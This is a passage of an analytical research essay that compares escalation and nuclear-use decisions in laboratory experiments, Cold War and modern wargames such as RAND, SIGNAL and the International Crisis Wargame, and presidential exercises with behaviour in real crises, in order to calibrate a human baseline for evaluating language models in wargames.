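In the human-shock study, participants faced the same choice twice, and in between they watched the volunteers receive the shocks. About a third then switched, mainly to spread the pain more evenly. A crisis is also a series of moves, and leaders may choose differently after seeing the first real casualties, which wargame players never see.

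### Rejecting an unfair offer

The ultimatum game is a simple laboratory model of costly retaliation. A proposer offers a responder a share of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, they divide the money as proposed, and if the responder rejects, both get nothing. Rejecting $2 out of $10 therefore costs the responder $2 and the proposer $8. People often reject such offers, apparently because they would rather lose the money than let an unfair offer go unpunished.

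Economists long found that raising the stakes in ultimatum games made little difference. Hoffman, McCabe and Smith (1996), for example, saw no significant change in offers or rejections when they increased the sum from $10 to $100. In *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games*, Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues (2011) tried much larger sums and designed their game to elicit frequent low offers, so that they could observe whether responders still rejected them when the stakes were high.

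The researchers ran the experiment in Indian villages and varied the stakes by a factor of 1,000. According to *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)* (2015), a blog's summary of the article, responders rejected only one offer in 24 at the highest stakes, around a year's income, but more than a quarter of offers at the next level down, about a month's income.

Very high stakes restrained retaliation, but when the sum was a month's income, many responders still gave up their offered share to punish the proposer. The rejection rate at the highest stakes is uncertain, because one rejection in 24 is compatible with a true rate as high as about 21 percent.

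As the stakes rose, proposers offered a smaller percentage of the money, though more in absolute terms. The design nudged them toward unfair offers, so their behavior is weaker evidence than the responders'. If we take the results at face value, higher stakes made proposers more demanding and responders more willing to give in. A leader can be in either position, and may move from one to the other within a single crisis.

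The 2019 meta-analysis by Larney, Rotella and Barclay found that larger stakes have almost no effect on ultimatum offers and slightly reduce generosity in dictator games. Because it pooled data on offers, it neither supports nor contradicts the drop in rejections.

All these studies compare small real stakes with large real ones, and an imaginary sum may not be equivalent to a very small real one. The ultimatum game also ends after one offer, whereas a leader who accepts a bad deal may face another demand later, which gives leaders a reason to retaliate that the villagers did not have.

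### Caution with real and imaginary money

Holt and Laury (2002) gave people a list of ten choices between a safer gamble and a riskier one. In the basic version, the safer gamble paid either $2.00 or $1.60, and the riskier one paid either $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of getting the higher prize was the same for both gambles, and it rose from 10 percent in the first choice to 100 percent in the last. If that chance is p, the average payoffs are

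**Safer gamble: 1.60 + 0.40p**

**Riskier gamble: 0.10 + 3.75p**

The riskier gamble pays more on average once p is above about 0.45. Someone who cared only about the average would therefore pick the safer gamble in the first four choices and the riskier one in the other six. Each safe choice beyond those four is a sign of caution.

With real money at this basic scale, people made about five safe choices. When Holt and Laury multiplied all the prizes by 20, the average rose to about six, and when they multiplied them by 90, it rose to about seven. At the top scale, someone who makes seven safe choices turns down a 70 percent chance of $346.50 and a 30 percent chance of $9 for a safer gamble that pays about $76 less on average. When the prizes were imaginary, people made about five safe choices regardless of the scale.

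Harrison and colleagues (2005) objected that everyone had made the low-stakes choices before the high-stakes ones, so the order could have produced some of the increase in caution, and their own experiment indicated that it had. Holt and Laury (2005) confirmed that the order exaggerated the effect, so the original estimates were probably too large. They then ran a new experiment in which each person in one group completed only one list. Caution still rose as real prizes grew, but barely changed as imaginary ones did.

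This is the best laboratory evidence that people in games take risks they would avoid in reality. Imagining a $346.50 prize did not make people as careful as having a real chance to win it. If players respond to casualties in the same way, a scenario with ten million deaths might make them hardly more careful than one with a hundred thousand.

Caution about money differs from restraint in a crisis. A leader who believes that enemy missiles are about to launch may think that waiting is a bigger gamble than using nuclear weapons, even though nuclear use usually looks like the reckless option. Holt and Laury's gambles also involved only gains, while leaders in a crisis often must choose among losses. Kahneman and Tversky found that people will gamble to escape a certain loss even when they would refuse an equivalent gamble for a gain. For a leader who expects to lose a war, escalation may be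 that kind of gamble.

### The hot-cold empathy gap

Calm people are poor at predicting how they will act when afraid, angry or in pain. The psychologist and economist George Loewenstein called this the hot-cold empathy gap, where "hot" refers to the emotional state and "cold" to the calm one. Colman and colleagues suggest that this gap could explain the results of both the money-for-pain experiment and the mouse experiment, since the people who answered on paper were calm and the people in the laboratory were not.

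Kang and Camerer (2013) asked participants to bid money to avoid eating each of fifty unpleasant foods. Participants bid more when they would actually have to eat the food than when the choice was imaginary, so in the imaginary case they had underestimated how much they would want to avoid it. For purchases, the difference usually runs the other way, with higher bids when the choice is imaginary. Colman and colleagues cite this study for the claim that people overestimate how bad such feelings will be, which is hard to reconcile with the bids.

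FeldmanHall and colleagues described their money-for-pain task to 88 people and asked whether participants would do more or less harm when it was real. Of the 88, 74 percent expected participants to keep less money in the real version. They were badly wrong when the real version was compared with the short written one, and there was no detectable difference between the real version and the fullest imaginary one. The survey doesn't prove that emotion was the reason, but it does undercut the common intuition that a real leader would be more careful than a wargame player, because most of the people surveyed had a similar intuition that real pain would make participants kinder.

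Brain imaging gives some support to the idea that real choices are more emotional than hypothetical ones. In *Differential neural circuitry and self-interest in real vs hypothetical moral decisions* (2012), real moral choices activated the amygdala and anterior cingulate, areas important for emotional and social processing, while hypothetical choices mostly activated a network associated with imagination.

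The empathy gap is a good reason to distrust what people say they would do in a crisis, but the direction of the error depends on which emotion the crisis produces. A calm player who underestimates fear will be bolder than a frightened leader, while one who underestimates anger or humiliation will be more forgiving than a leader whose ships have just been sunk.

### Which way real stakes push

The table lists the main results. The experiments compare real stakes with imaginary ones, except in the ultimatum game, where the comparison is between larger and smaller real stakes.

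| Experiment | Behavior with real or larger stakes | What it suggests about real stakes |
|---|---|---|
| FeldmanHall and colleagues, short written version | Kept £12.52 instead of £1.53 while another person got shocks | They weaken restraint |
| FeldmanHall and colleagues, fullest imaginary version | No detectable change | They make little difference |
| Bostyn and colleagues, mice | 84% instead of 66% redirected the shock | They make people readier to do harm, or keener to limit the total |
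| Gold and colleagues, meals | 80% instead of 91% (British) and 49% instead of 73% (Chinese) redirected the loss | The opposite of the mouse result |
| Andersen and colleagues, responders | Rejected 1 offer in 24 instead of more than a quarter | They restrain retaliation |
| Andersen and colleagues, proposers | Offered a smaller percentage | They encourage harder demands |
| Holt and Laury, gambles | About seven safe choices instead of five | They restrain risk-taking |
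| Kang and Camerer, unpleasant food | Bid more to avoid eating it | They strengthen the wish to avoid harm to oneself |

The experiments measure different things, and some are much better than others, so counting the rows on each side would be a mistake. In most of them, people looked after themselves more when the stakes were real. They kept their money at someone else's expense, accepted unfair offers when the sum to be divided was around a year's income, protected their winnings and paid to avoid disgusting food. In the dictator games, too, people usually kept more when the money was real. The two experiments that contradict each other, the mouse and meal experiments, can't test this idea because the person deciding had nothing to gain or lose either way.

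Real stakes increased restraint in experiments such as the ultimatum game, where responders who retaliated also lost money, and reduced it in others such as FeldmanHall's, where someone else felt the shocks. The difference may depend on who bears the harm, but this pattern was found after the fact in a handful of studies, so it is a hypothesis at best.

### From the laboratory to a nuclear crisis

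Laboratory stakes are usually small, and even the exceptions are far below those of a war. In *The Impact of Incentive Payments on Outcomes for Common Experimental Methods*, a white paper for the US Department of Agriculture, Rosch, Fooks and colleagues (2019) found that most of the studies they reviewed used a narrow range of fairly small payments. They could not rule out that the effect of payments on performance changes direction as the sums grow. Extrapolating from small sums can mislead. In the ultimatum game, an economist who had seen the results for $10 and $100 would have wrongly predicted frequent rejections at a year's income too. The step from a year's income to the destruction of a city is far larger than the step from $100 to a year's income, and no experiment covers any of it.

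The stakes in most of these experiments are also personal, because the participant keeps the money or eats the food. A president's decision mostly affects other people, so the money-for-pain experiment is the closest in structure, with the leader's political survival in place of the £20 and foreign or even domestic lives in place of the volunteer. The comparison is probably unfair to many leaders, who may care about their citizens far more than a participant cares about a stranger's pain. Leaders also have advisers, staff and opponents who can talk them out of a selfish decision, while the participants decided alone.

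The harm in the laboratory is reversible, or at least brief, because ethics boards would not permit anything worse. A shock passes, and a participant who regrets paying too little can pay more in the next round. A leader who knows that a decision can't be undone might wait, in which case the experiments understate how much real stakes restrain people. But a leader who fears that the enemy may destroy the missiles before they can be fired also faces an irreversible loss from waiting. These experiments don't show which consideration would matter more.

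For these reasons, laboratory experiments can't show how much real stakes shift human behavior between games and real crises, or reliably show the direction of the shift. They do suggest when the direction might change. If real stakes mainly make people protect themselves, their effect should depend on who would be harmed by escalation. A nuclear exchange with a rival who can retaliate threatens the leader's own life and country, so leaders should be more restrained than players. They could be less restrained than players when the enemy can't hit back, because most of the harm then falls on other people and the leader may keep the gain.

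Wargames about those two situations might then need corrections in opposite directions. If a language model matched the human players in both and would act the same way in reality, it would be more aggressive than real leaders facing a nuclear rival and more cautious than real leaders facing a weak one.

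## What missing consequences do to wargame players

People who design and run wargames make arguments about how the lack of real consequences affects play. Some imply that players escalate more than leaders would, and others that they escalate less. Most are based on experience rather than measurement, but they are specific enough to test by comparing games that differ in the relevant ways.

### Reasons to expect more escalation in games

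Wargame players tend to be more aggressive than they would be with real lives at stake, according to *The Epistemology of War Gaming* (Rubel, 2006). Rubel, who then chaired the Wargaming Department at the US Naval War College, also blames the lack of subordinates. Players have no officers at sea to object when they put ships in needless danger, as a real commander's officers soon would. In Cold War games, one side often lost its amphibious groups, the ships that carry landing forces, because its players had left them exposed.

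Rubel had seen a lot of games, so his testimony deserves some weight. But he gives no figures, and the lost ships seem to reflect carelessness as much as aggression.

He still thinks games produce "indicative" knowledge, meaning they can reveal possibilities in a future conflict and some links between causes and effects, without predicting what will happen. If exposed ships keep sinking in a game, the navy has learned something about how vulnerable they are, even if no real admiral would have left them there. This is a reasonable defense of wargames, but it doesn't apply to how often players go to war.

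Perla and McGrady (2011), in *Why Wargaming Works*, also concede that "real people do not die in wargames", and that the thought "it's only a game" frees players to do things they otherwise wouldn't. But they argue that a good game engages the mind in a way closer to real life than to a novel or film. According to the psychology they cite, people briefly believe whatever they read before a slower process sorts fact from fiction. In one experiment, students who had read a suspenseful account of George Washington's election took longer to confirm that he was the first president, as if the story had made them briefly doubt it. Perla and McGrady argue that players believe more deeply than readers because players have to act on the story.

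They admit the experiment "doesn't prove much". One step in their argument is also awkward. They say the slower, skeptical process is more active when people can take real action on what they have read, but if that applied to moves in a game, players would be more skeptical than readers.

There is better evidence that games can stir strong feelings. In Dark Winter, a 2001 exercise about a smallpox attack, former senator Sam Nunn played the president and later told Congress about the "simulated shock, stress, and horror". Perla and McGrady present this as a warning because they think the designers greatly exaggerated how easily smallpox spreads. An immersive game can therefore be wrong about the facts, and might even frighten players more than the real event would frighten leaders.

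In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) cite a similar report from the economist and nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling that players came to see a game as real or as "one that could be real". The second description is much weaker than the first, because a player can find a scenario entirely plausible and still know that no one will be hurt.

Lin-Greenberg and colleagues claim more broadly that wargames have ecological validity, meaning that people behave in them much as they do in the real world. Tecott lists their four reasons: games are immersive, they can use elite players who resemble real decision-makers, players interact as officials do, and players face the results of their own decisions. She objects that a game can be more realistic than a survey and still not be realistic enough to support conclusions about the world.

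Players who face no real consequences may also choose the nuclear option out of curiosity, since it could easily seem the most interesting one on the list. Emery, who wrote *Moral Choices Without Moral Language*, a history of the 1950s RAND games, suggests that some players may have launched nuclear weapons to push the boundaries deliberately.

The people who run a game may want a fight too. In the Naval War College's Global War Game of 2000, a small group of experts stood in for the national leadership. According to Rubel, the game's directors pressured this group into deciding quickly and aggressively, which allowed the military players to strike first and win overwhelmingly. A real cabinet might have debated longer before acting.

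Rules can have the same effect. Rubel points out that every game has a set end or specific victory conditions, so players don't have to provide for a "tomorrow" after the last move. A player trying to win on points can sacrifice an army that a real leader would need next year, and a player who knows which turn is last can attack then without fear of retaliation.

One recent remark suggests that these pressures prevail overall. Panda and Reddie (2026) write in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that states' public statements overstate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, and add in parentheses that wargame data do too. Reddie helped design SIGNAL, so he knows such data well. But he and Panda call the observation anecdotal and give no figures, which would be hard to produce because nobody knows how willing states really are.

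### Reasons to expect less

Players often know one another, and Perla and McGrady note that these real relationships limit how people behave in a game. An officer who starts a nuclear war in a game may have to work with the other players the next day. Pauly's study of official American games, which Emery summarizes, also found that players worried about their reputation among peers.

Leaders also have colleagues, and those colleagues can resign, leak or remove them from office. An audience therefore makes players more restrained than leaders only if players care more than leaders do about looking responsible.

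Players also have no public to answer to. In the RAND social scientists' game, the American team did not have to give special weight to the domestic constraints on real American foreign policy. The players therefore faced no pressure from voters who wanted revenge or voters who feared war. The lack of a public reduces escalation only in crises where the real public would demand revenge.

Two more arguments are inferences from the same premise, not findings about games. A player who loses an imaginary city has nobody to mourn, and so has less reason to want revenge. Nuclear strategists have also long feared that a state that expects to lose its missiles will launch them first. Players can't be killed by a surprise attack, so they may wait calmly when a frightened leader would not.

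| What a game lacks or adds | Expected effect on players | Source or basis |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody dies | More escalation | Rubel; Panda and Reddie suggest the same direction |
| No subordinates protest | More escalation | Rubel |
| Curiosity has no price | More escalation | *Moral Choices Without Moral Language*, as one possibility |
| Directors want a fight | More escalation | Rubel |
| Victory conditions | More escalation, if force helps a player win | Rubel |
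| A known last turn | More escalation | Rubel; Reddie and Goldblum |
| Colleagues watch | Less escalation, if they value restraint | Perla and McGrady |
| No public to answer to | Less escalation, if the public would want revenge | Inference from the RAND rules |
| No casualties to avenge | Less escalation | Inference |
| No fear of being struck first | Less escalation | Inference |

The list has more entries for "more escalation", but the net effect could still go either way, because a single powerful emotion could outweigh all the effects of points and last turns.

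### The two RAND games

In the mid-1950s, two groups at RAND, the mathematicians and the social scientists, each built a "Cold War Game". In the mathematicians' version, a few players jointly ran 19 countries with simple economies, moving pegs and chips on boards that everyone could see. One round opened with the United States and the Soviet Union dropping hydrogen bombs on each other, and then a third player, a made-up Middle East, occupied both. The final round covered about two years of game time and ended when atomic war broke out.

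The social scientists played their version four times between February 1955 and April 1956. The last round involved 13 people, including three senior diplomats, and lasted most of a month. Teams representing the United States, the Soviet Union and Western Europe secretly submitted written moves to referees, while a "Nature" committee supplied events outside any government's control, such as famines and the deaths of important people. No team used a nuclear weapon in any of the four rounds.

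Emery attributes the difference to realism. He reasons that if self-interest or the logic of deterrence were enough to restrain players, both games should have stayed peaceful. He also cites W. P. Davison, who wrote that players in the social scientists' game felt a "crushing responsibility", and that people who had called for bold policies in classrooms or in print became cautious once they had to make policy themselves.

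Davison's observation is more useful than the contrast between the two games because it compares the same people in two situations. However, it is still an impression, and the two situations were talking and playing, neither of which could start a war.

The contrast between the games has several other possible explanations, and the best is probably the mathematicians' rules, under which a hydrogen bomb's damage was set by a table of losses. In the table as Emery reproduces it, an attack by a country that had not yet been hit that year could destroy 50 percent of the target's capital and 30 percent of its population. If the attacker had already been hit, the figures fell to 30 and 15 percent. (The heaviest level of attack did the same damage in all cases.) A player who struck first could therefore expect a much weaker reply, so self-interest alone might explain the early bombs.

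The social scientists' rules, by contrast, discouraged escalation. Their players were experts, and the teams other than the American one had to act as they thought their governments really would. No government had used a nuclear weapon since 1945, so an accurate imitation would usually have been peaceful. Referees could also reject a move as unreasonable. At least once, the Soviet team chose a "peaceful" foreign policy that divided the NATO allies, which gave the players little reason to use nuclear weapons.

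Emery acknowledges that it isn't certain why the mathematicians were so ready to launch. Immersion may well have helped restrain the social scientists, but the two games also differed in their players, rules, instructions and referees, so comparing them can't show how much. To find out, a researcher would have to keep those fixed and vary only how vividly the game presented the consequences.

### The International Crisis Wargame

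Schneider and colleagues ran a much larger game, with 580 players in 115 teams. The players ranged from students to a former head of state, and more than half had at least 15 years of professional experience. Teams of four to six people played a national cabinet and spent about three hours on two scenarios.

The teams faced no opponent, and nobody judged whether their moves succeeded. In each scenario, a team discussed the crisis, chose from a list of 16 actions and wrote a plan, and then the scenario ended. This made the teams' choices directly comparable, because every team had the same information about the crisis apart from the experimental treatment.

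In the first scenario, a nuclear-armed neighbor called Other State incites a revolt in a region of the players' country, takes control of the region and threatens to defend it by any means, including nuclear weapons. In the second, Other State invades and mobilizes its nuclear forces, and the players learn that it is considering a preemptive nuclear strike.

The researchers randomly varied two facts about cyber weapons. Some teams had an "exploit", a cyberattack that would probably stop Other State from launching nuclear weapons for a while. Some had a "vulnerability", which meant that Other State could probably do the same to them. The rest of the design was the same for all teams.

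| Condition | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Nuclear attack, first scenario | Nuclear attack, second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 0% | 11% |
| Exploit only | 41% | 0% | 21% |
| All teams | 33% | 0% | 9% |

In the second scenario, 81 percent of all teams put their nuclear forces on alert. The figure was almost 90 percent among teams with the exploit and lowest among teams with only the vulnerability.

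These results count against the view that players will launch nuclear weapons simply because nothing happens if they do. The enemy couldn't retaliate, and with no next turn, no team had to face the results of its plan. Yet at most about ten teams used nuclear weapons, even after an invasion. In surveys, players wrote that they wanted to avoid nuclear war "at all cost". One who pushed for nuclear use reported being "overruled and impeached" by the rest of the cabinet.

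The players also had no score to maximize and had to persuade several colleagues, so their restraint may come partly from playing in a group. The game can't show whether they held back because they were averse to nuclear war or because they didn't want to look reckless in front of naval officers.

The vulnerability comes close to testing the fear of being struck first. Teams that had it knew the enemy might disable their weapons at any moment, which many strategists would expect to push them to launch early. None of the teams with only the vulnerability launched, and many of their players said it made them more restrained, often because they doubted their weapons would work. The strategists may be wrong about real leaders, or they may be right and the players may have understood the danger without feeling it.

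The effect of the exploit looks real. If it made no difference and about half the teams had it, the chance that all nine or ten nuclear attacks would come from those teams is less than one in 500. The overall rate of 9 percent is much less meaningful, because it averages four conditions that the researchers chose. They made the exploit more powerful than such a weapon is likely to be, so that if it had no effect they could rule out weakness as the reason. Without the exploit, the rate would presumably have been about zero, and if every team had had the exploit and none the vulnerability, it would have been about 21 percent.

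How restrained the players look also depends on where the threshold for escalation is set. In the second scenario, 82 percent of the exploit-only teams and 92 percent of the teams with both features attacked Other State's nuclear command system. Many players considered this a less escalatory option because it was covert. They faced no real enemy, which might have disagreed after suddenly losing contact with its missiles.

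The count of attacks excludes some nuclear orders in the teams' plans. One team gave lower-level commanders authority to retaliate if Other State launched a nuclear attack or successfully hacked the command system. Another wanted to publicize "dead hand" orders to launch weapons automatically. With an opponent in the game, some of these orders might have been carried out. Schneider and colleagues had worried that a single move would encourage unrepresentative, one-off actions, but were partly reassured because many teams wrote "if-then" plans or said they were saving the exploit for later. Those plans also suggest that a longer game could have had more nuclear use.

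### SIGNAL

The rules of SIGNAL partly explain the 73 percent rate of nuclear use that Reddie and Goldblum's results imply. Players competed for the highest relative score in building, resources and territory, none of which took deaths into account. A high-yield nuclear weapon permanently destroyed six spaces on the map, and a low-yield one destroyed a single space.

Reddie sees the scoring as a strength. In the World Economic Forum article *Researchers want you to play this game to understand the risks*, he said that survey respondents have "no skin in the game", while players who know how to win are arguably more likely to respond as they really would. Players seem to have taken the contest seriously. They made and broke alliances, and some asked for promises not to use nuclear weapons first.

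Scoring gives players a stake in points, and whether that makes them act more like leaders depends on what earns points. If destroying a rival's territory improves a player's relative position, a stronger desire to win will lead to more nuclear strikes. Deducting points for every city destroyed on either side would instead make highly motivated players avoid such strikes.

Players also knew which round would be the last, so they could attack in it without facing later consequences. Without that round, the share of games with nuclear use falls to about 63 percent, but removing any round would have lowered it. If every game ran for all five rounds, the chance that a game with no nuclear use so far would turn nuclear averaged about 22 percent per round in the first four rounds and was about 26 percent in the last. Knowing when the game would end therefore seems to have added little nuclear use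 in the last round itself. It may have mattered earlier, though, since a player who expects an attack in round five has a reason to attack in round four.

SIGNAL's 73 percent and the International Crisis Wargame's 9 percent seem to describe very different people, but the two figures count different things. The 9 percent is the share of teams that used nuclear weapons when each had one opportunity. The 73 percent is the share of games in which either of two players used them at any point in up to five rounds, which gave them as many as ten opportunities. Let h be the chance of nuclear use at each opportunity, and assume that it is always the same and that the opportunities are independent. Then

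**1 − (1 − h)¹⁰ = 0.73**

and h is about 12 percent. A rate of 9 percent per opportunity, repeated ten times, would give nuclear use in 61 percent of games.

The assumptions are crude, because the wargame's second scenario began with an invasion while SIGNAL players started with towns to build, and one written plan might cover more events than one round. The calculation shows that most of the gap between the headline figures could come from how many opportunities players had, but it doesn't show that the two sets of players were equally aggressive. Payne's 95 percent for language models is also a share of whole games, so comparing it with the 9 percent would be a mistake.

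SIGNAL's players also made decisions alone instead of in teams. Those who reported knowledge of nuclear issues had about 26 percent lower odds of using nuclear weapons first, so this knowledge may have made them somewhat more careful, but the difference was not significant at the usual 5 percent level.

In Reddie and Goldblum's survey version of the game, 208 respondents advised a leader through three short scenarios involving a foreign military base, a cyberattack and a nuclear threat. The published coefficients imply that 33 percent recommended nuclear use when only high-yield weapons were available, and 64 percent when low-yield and other tailored weapons were also available. In the game itself, about 36 percent of the nuclear-armed players used nuclear weapons first, regardless of which weapons they had.

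The comparison does not establish that the game restrained people who had tailored weapons, because survey respondents could recommend as many actions as they liked and the tailored condition gave them more nuclear options to tick. Only about 9 percent ranked nuclear use as their top recommendation with high-yield weapons alone, and about 15 percent with tailored weapons. Depending on how the researcher counts recommendations, the survey respondents were either more aggressive than the players or much less so.

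Games and surveys may differ more reliably in how attentive participants are. When Schneider and colleagues compared an online version of their game with an identical survey, 97.5 percent of players answered questions about the scenario correctly, against 73 percent of survey respondents. People who haven't understood a crisis may choose at random, which, like boredom, inflates the rate of rare acts. That is a good reason to prefer games to surveys, but it concerns only attentiveness, and leaders in a crisis are presumably attentive.

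SIGNAL's designers also built a board game version while developing the online one. Reddie and Goldblum planned a separate article comparing the board game, online game, tabletop exercise and survey. Such a comparison could show whether sitting across from an opponent changes how readily players use nuclear weapons.

### What one game can reveal about another

A researcher could test most of the mechanisms above by changing one rule at a time. Hiding the number of rounds would isolate the effect of a known ending, and letting colleagues see only some of the players' moves would isolate the effect of an audience. If removing the points cut nuclear use by half, then half of the original rate would be due to scoring and should not be part of the standard for judging language models.

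These experiments would still not measure the human stakes shift, Hr − Hg, which is how much people's escalation changes when a crisis is real. Suppose 40 percent of teams use nuclear weapons in a plain game and 10 percent do in an immersive game of the same crisis. The two stakes shifts then differ by 30 points, whatever real leaders would do. If leaders would use nuclear weapons in 2 percent of such crises, the shifts are −38 and −8 points, and the immersive game is the better yardstick. If leaders would use them in 30 percent, the shifts are −10 and +20 points, and the plain game is better, even if everyone who played it found it less realistic.

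Extrapolating from immersive games to reality assumes that the two differ only in degree. If each step toward realism made players more careful, real danger might then make them more careful still. Emery's account of the RAND games encourages this inference, and it may be right. But while a vivid scenario can restrain players by giving them a sense of responsibility, it is less likely to give them the grief and anger of people whose sailors have just drowned, or the fear that a missile is already on its way. If those emotions push leaders toward escalation, making games more immersive could move players' behavior further from that of leaders, and comparing the games with one another would not reveal it.

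## Exercises compared with real crises

Some people who ran or played Cold War games also studied real crises or worked in government during them, and they recorded how they thought the games compared with the crises. Their judgments are the most direct evidence of how people's behavior differs between hypothetical and real stakes, but very little of this evidence is quantitative.

### Three imaginary crises in Europe

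In the early 1960s, RAND staff played through three hypothetical crises set in Europe between 1966 and 1969. In *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises*, Averch and Lavin (1964) described the method and asked whether the players had escalated more than real governments would.

In each game a Blue team played the United States, a Red team played the Soviet Union, and a Control team ran the game and played nearly every other country. The players included Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, and James Schlesinger, who became secretary of defense. Players could negotiate, make threats, fight a limited war with conventional or tactical nuclear weapons, or start a general war.

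The designers changed the format for each game. The first took two afternoons, and the teams revealed their plans to each other in open discussion, which spoiled the secrecy that real governments rely on. The second lasted five mornings, with the teams planning separately. The third lasted two weeks, and the teams met on alternate mornings so that each could respond to the other. Its Blue team had a president and a secretary of state, who outranked the secretary of defense and the military chief.

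Averch and Lavin considered it "moot" whether a real European crisis would stop at a lower level of violence than the players reached, because both superpowers had vital interests and prestige at stake there, but they thought real escalation might be much slower. Their memorandum is about method, so it gives no count of how often players fought or used nuclear weapons. They judged the exercises against their own knowledge of real crises such as Cuba and Berlin, not against a dataset.

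They blamed the speed mainly on the teams' limited ways to talk. Red and Blue could exchange only formal notes and hot-line messages, all of which passed through Control. They had no ambassadors to sound out the other side in private and no go-betweens whose words they could later disown. A team tended to look weak if it sent a note without a military move or tried to calm things down. A team that waited often lost its best options, whereas real governments can take time to find out what the other side wants.

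The teams' own habits made this worse. Red usually matched each Blue move, which Averch and Lavin thought was more common in the games than in history. In the Cuban missile crisis, for example, an equal reply to American pressure might have included Soviet pressure on Berlin, but the Soviets never applied it. Blue would try a few small steps, see Red match them, and then take a much bigger one.

Control also wanted the game to continue. In the third game, Red heard that an important smaller country was wavering and told Control it was willing to accept Blue's terms. Control then changed the smaller country's behavior to keep the crisis going. Some of the escalation in that game may have happened only because the referees prevented a settlement.

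These are good reasons to think the games escalated too quickly, but almost none of them concerns hypothetical stakes. Real governments that could exchange only screened notes might also escalate quickly. Averch and Lavin say that no game can reproduce the emotional environment of a crisis, but they don't say whether more emotion would have made the players bolder or more careful.

A language model in the same game would have the same few ways to communicate, so that limit might not distort the comparison between human and model play. The absence of fear might distort it, because it might affect only the people.

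### Officials who played and governed

Official American games from the same period seem to have been calmer. Pauly (2018), in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, examined the records of 26 games from 1958 to 1972 and found that the players, who included senior political and military leaders, generally decided against nuclear attacks. Schelling, who designed some of the games, recalled that it was very hard to keep a crisis going because the players kept calming it down.

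Ludvik (2019), reviewing Pauly's study in *Article Review 120*, says that perhaps the best illustration of the games' realism is a remark by John McNaughton, a Pentagon aide who knew Schelling's games from experience. During the Cuban missile crisis, McNaughton said, "This crisis sure demonstrates how realistic Schelling's games are."

McNaughton's remark is unusual evidence because he made the comparison during a crisis rather than years later. But he could have meant that the arguments, the confusion or the choices were similar, and he was an aide, not the person who had to decide, so the remark doesn't show that presidents use force as often as players do.

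Other players also found games convincing. For *A Survey Study of the M.I.T. Political-Military Gaming Experience*, Barringer and Whaley (1965) received responses from 82 of the 148 people who had played in nine games at MIT. Almost two-thirds described their involvement as extreme or intense, and very few thought the lack of real penalties had spoiled the atmosphere of crisis. Barringer and Whaley still warned that the lack of penalties might change players' decisions, for example by making them take more risks. A game could therefore reproduce how a cabinet argues without reproducing what it decides, which is compatible with McNaughton's remark.

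Real pressure may also push people in different directions. *The Value of Nuclear Crisis Simulations* (Anderson, 2022) quotes Robert Kennedy, who advised his brother during the Cuban missile crisis and saw the pressure bring out unsuspected strengths in some people and overwhelm others. If he was right, the change in behavior between an exercise and a real crisis may differ from one leader to the next.

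The DETEX game, from Pauly's collection, is a tougher test of players' restraint. Its designers tried to make small tactical nuclear weapons as attractive and low-risk as they could. The American players still declined to use them, because they did not see how nuclear bombing would deter further attacks. If officials launched nuclear weapons in games simply because doing so had no real consequences, they should have launched them here.

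Ludvik mainly objects that Pauly gives too little detail about most of the scenarios. One appears only as a "Poland crisis". It may have resembled the Soviet invasions of Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, which NATO forces watched from across the border. Nobody would expect nuclear use in such a crisis, so its absence would reveal little about the players' restraint. This objection largely doesn't apply to DETEX, but DETEX is a single game. Ludvik also finds about a quarter of Pauly's coding decisions debatable, but these concern the players' reasons for holding back, not whether they did.

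The officials Pauly studied were also much more cautious than undergraduates who played similar games at Stanford in the 1960s. If leaders are as cautious as those officials, a model that matched the students would be too aggressive.

Vietnam is a rare case in which a war game can be compared with a real war over the same conflict. According to the Hoover Institution's *Sigma I-64 Presidential Library Box 30 Withdrawal Sheets*, three teams of about 15 people from the government, the military and the intelligence agencies played Sigma I-64 in April 1964. A second game, Sigma II-64, followed. The real war went much like the simulated one that the Harvard Political Review describes, in which the players ruled out an American nuclear attack and then fought their way into a quagmire with no plausible path to victory.

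The game seems to have been about right both at the nuclear threshold and below it, which is less likely to be a coincidence than a single match would be. However, a speaker in the Hoover Institution's *Games People Play* says that officials often referred back to the lessons of the Cuban crisis as they played. Some of their restraint may therefore have come from experience of a real crisis, which a student or an online volunteer would not have had.

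### Presidents in exercises

On October 6, 1977, President Jimmy Carter and his senior advisers joined a secret conference call and responded to a simulated Soviet missile attack. The National Security Archive (2024), which published declassified records of the exercise, describes it as the first of its kind to involve a president. Planners had prepared three possible responses. At least two were huge strikes, probably with hundreds of warheads and possibly well over a thousand.

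The Archive thinks Carter probably authorized retaliation, but no available document records his decision. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff told participants to destroy any tapes or transcripts. It is also unclear whether Carter would have launched before or after the Soviet missiles landed. His known complaints were practical. More than 20 people were on the line, most of them strangers to him, and he wanted a shorter checklist instead of the thick handbook of options.

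In office, Carter favored deep cuts in nuclear forces and never used a nuclear weapon. The closest real parallel to his exercise came on November 9, 1979, when the early-warning system falsely reported a Soviet attack. Unredacted's *False Warning of a Nuclear Missile Attack on the United States* (2012) quotes Robert Gates, later secretary of defense, as saying that Carter's national security adviser was woken at three in the morning with news that about 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. A Pentagon aide had proposed almost the same scenario, with more than 250 missiles, for one of the 1977 exercises.

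The 1979 warning was false, as was another that the U.S. State Department dates to June 1980, and the United States did not retaliate. Players in an exercise can take the attack for granted, but officials who receive a real warning have a good reason to wait because it may be a mistake.

Ronald Reagan's exercise is even weaker evidence of how a president would choose. According to the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan and Nuclear War*, he received his first full briefing on nuclear war plans on February 26, 1982, and a large exercise called Ivy League 82 began three days later. Reagan only observed, while former secretary of state William Rogers played the president. Planners had written in a May 1981 memorandum, more than nine months earlier, that the exercise would include American nuclear retaliation, so the retaliation isn't evidence of what Rogers would have chosen, let alone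 Reagan.

What Reagan thought of the exercise "remains unknown". He hated the idea of having to make such a decision, and before he took office some of his advisers wondered whether he would retaliate at all. He later tried to negotiate the abolition of nuclear weapons, but he also approved detailed plans for keeping a government running through a nuclear war.

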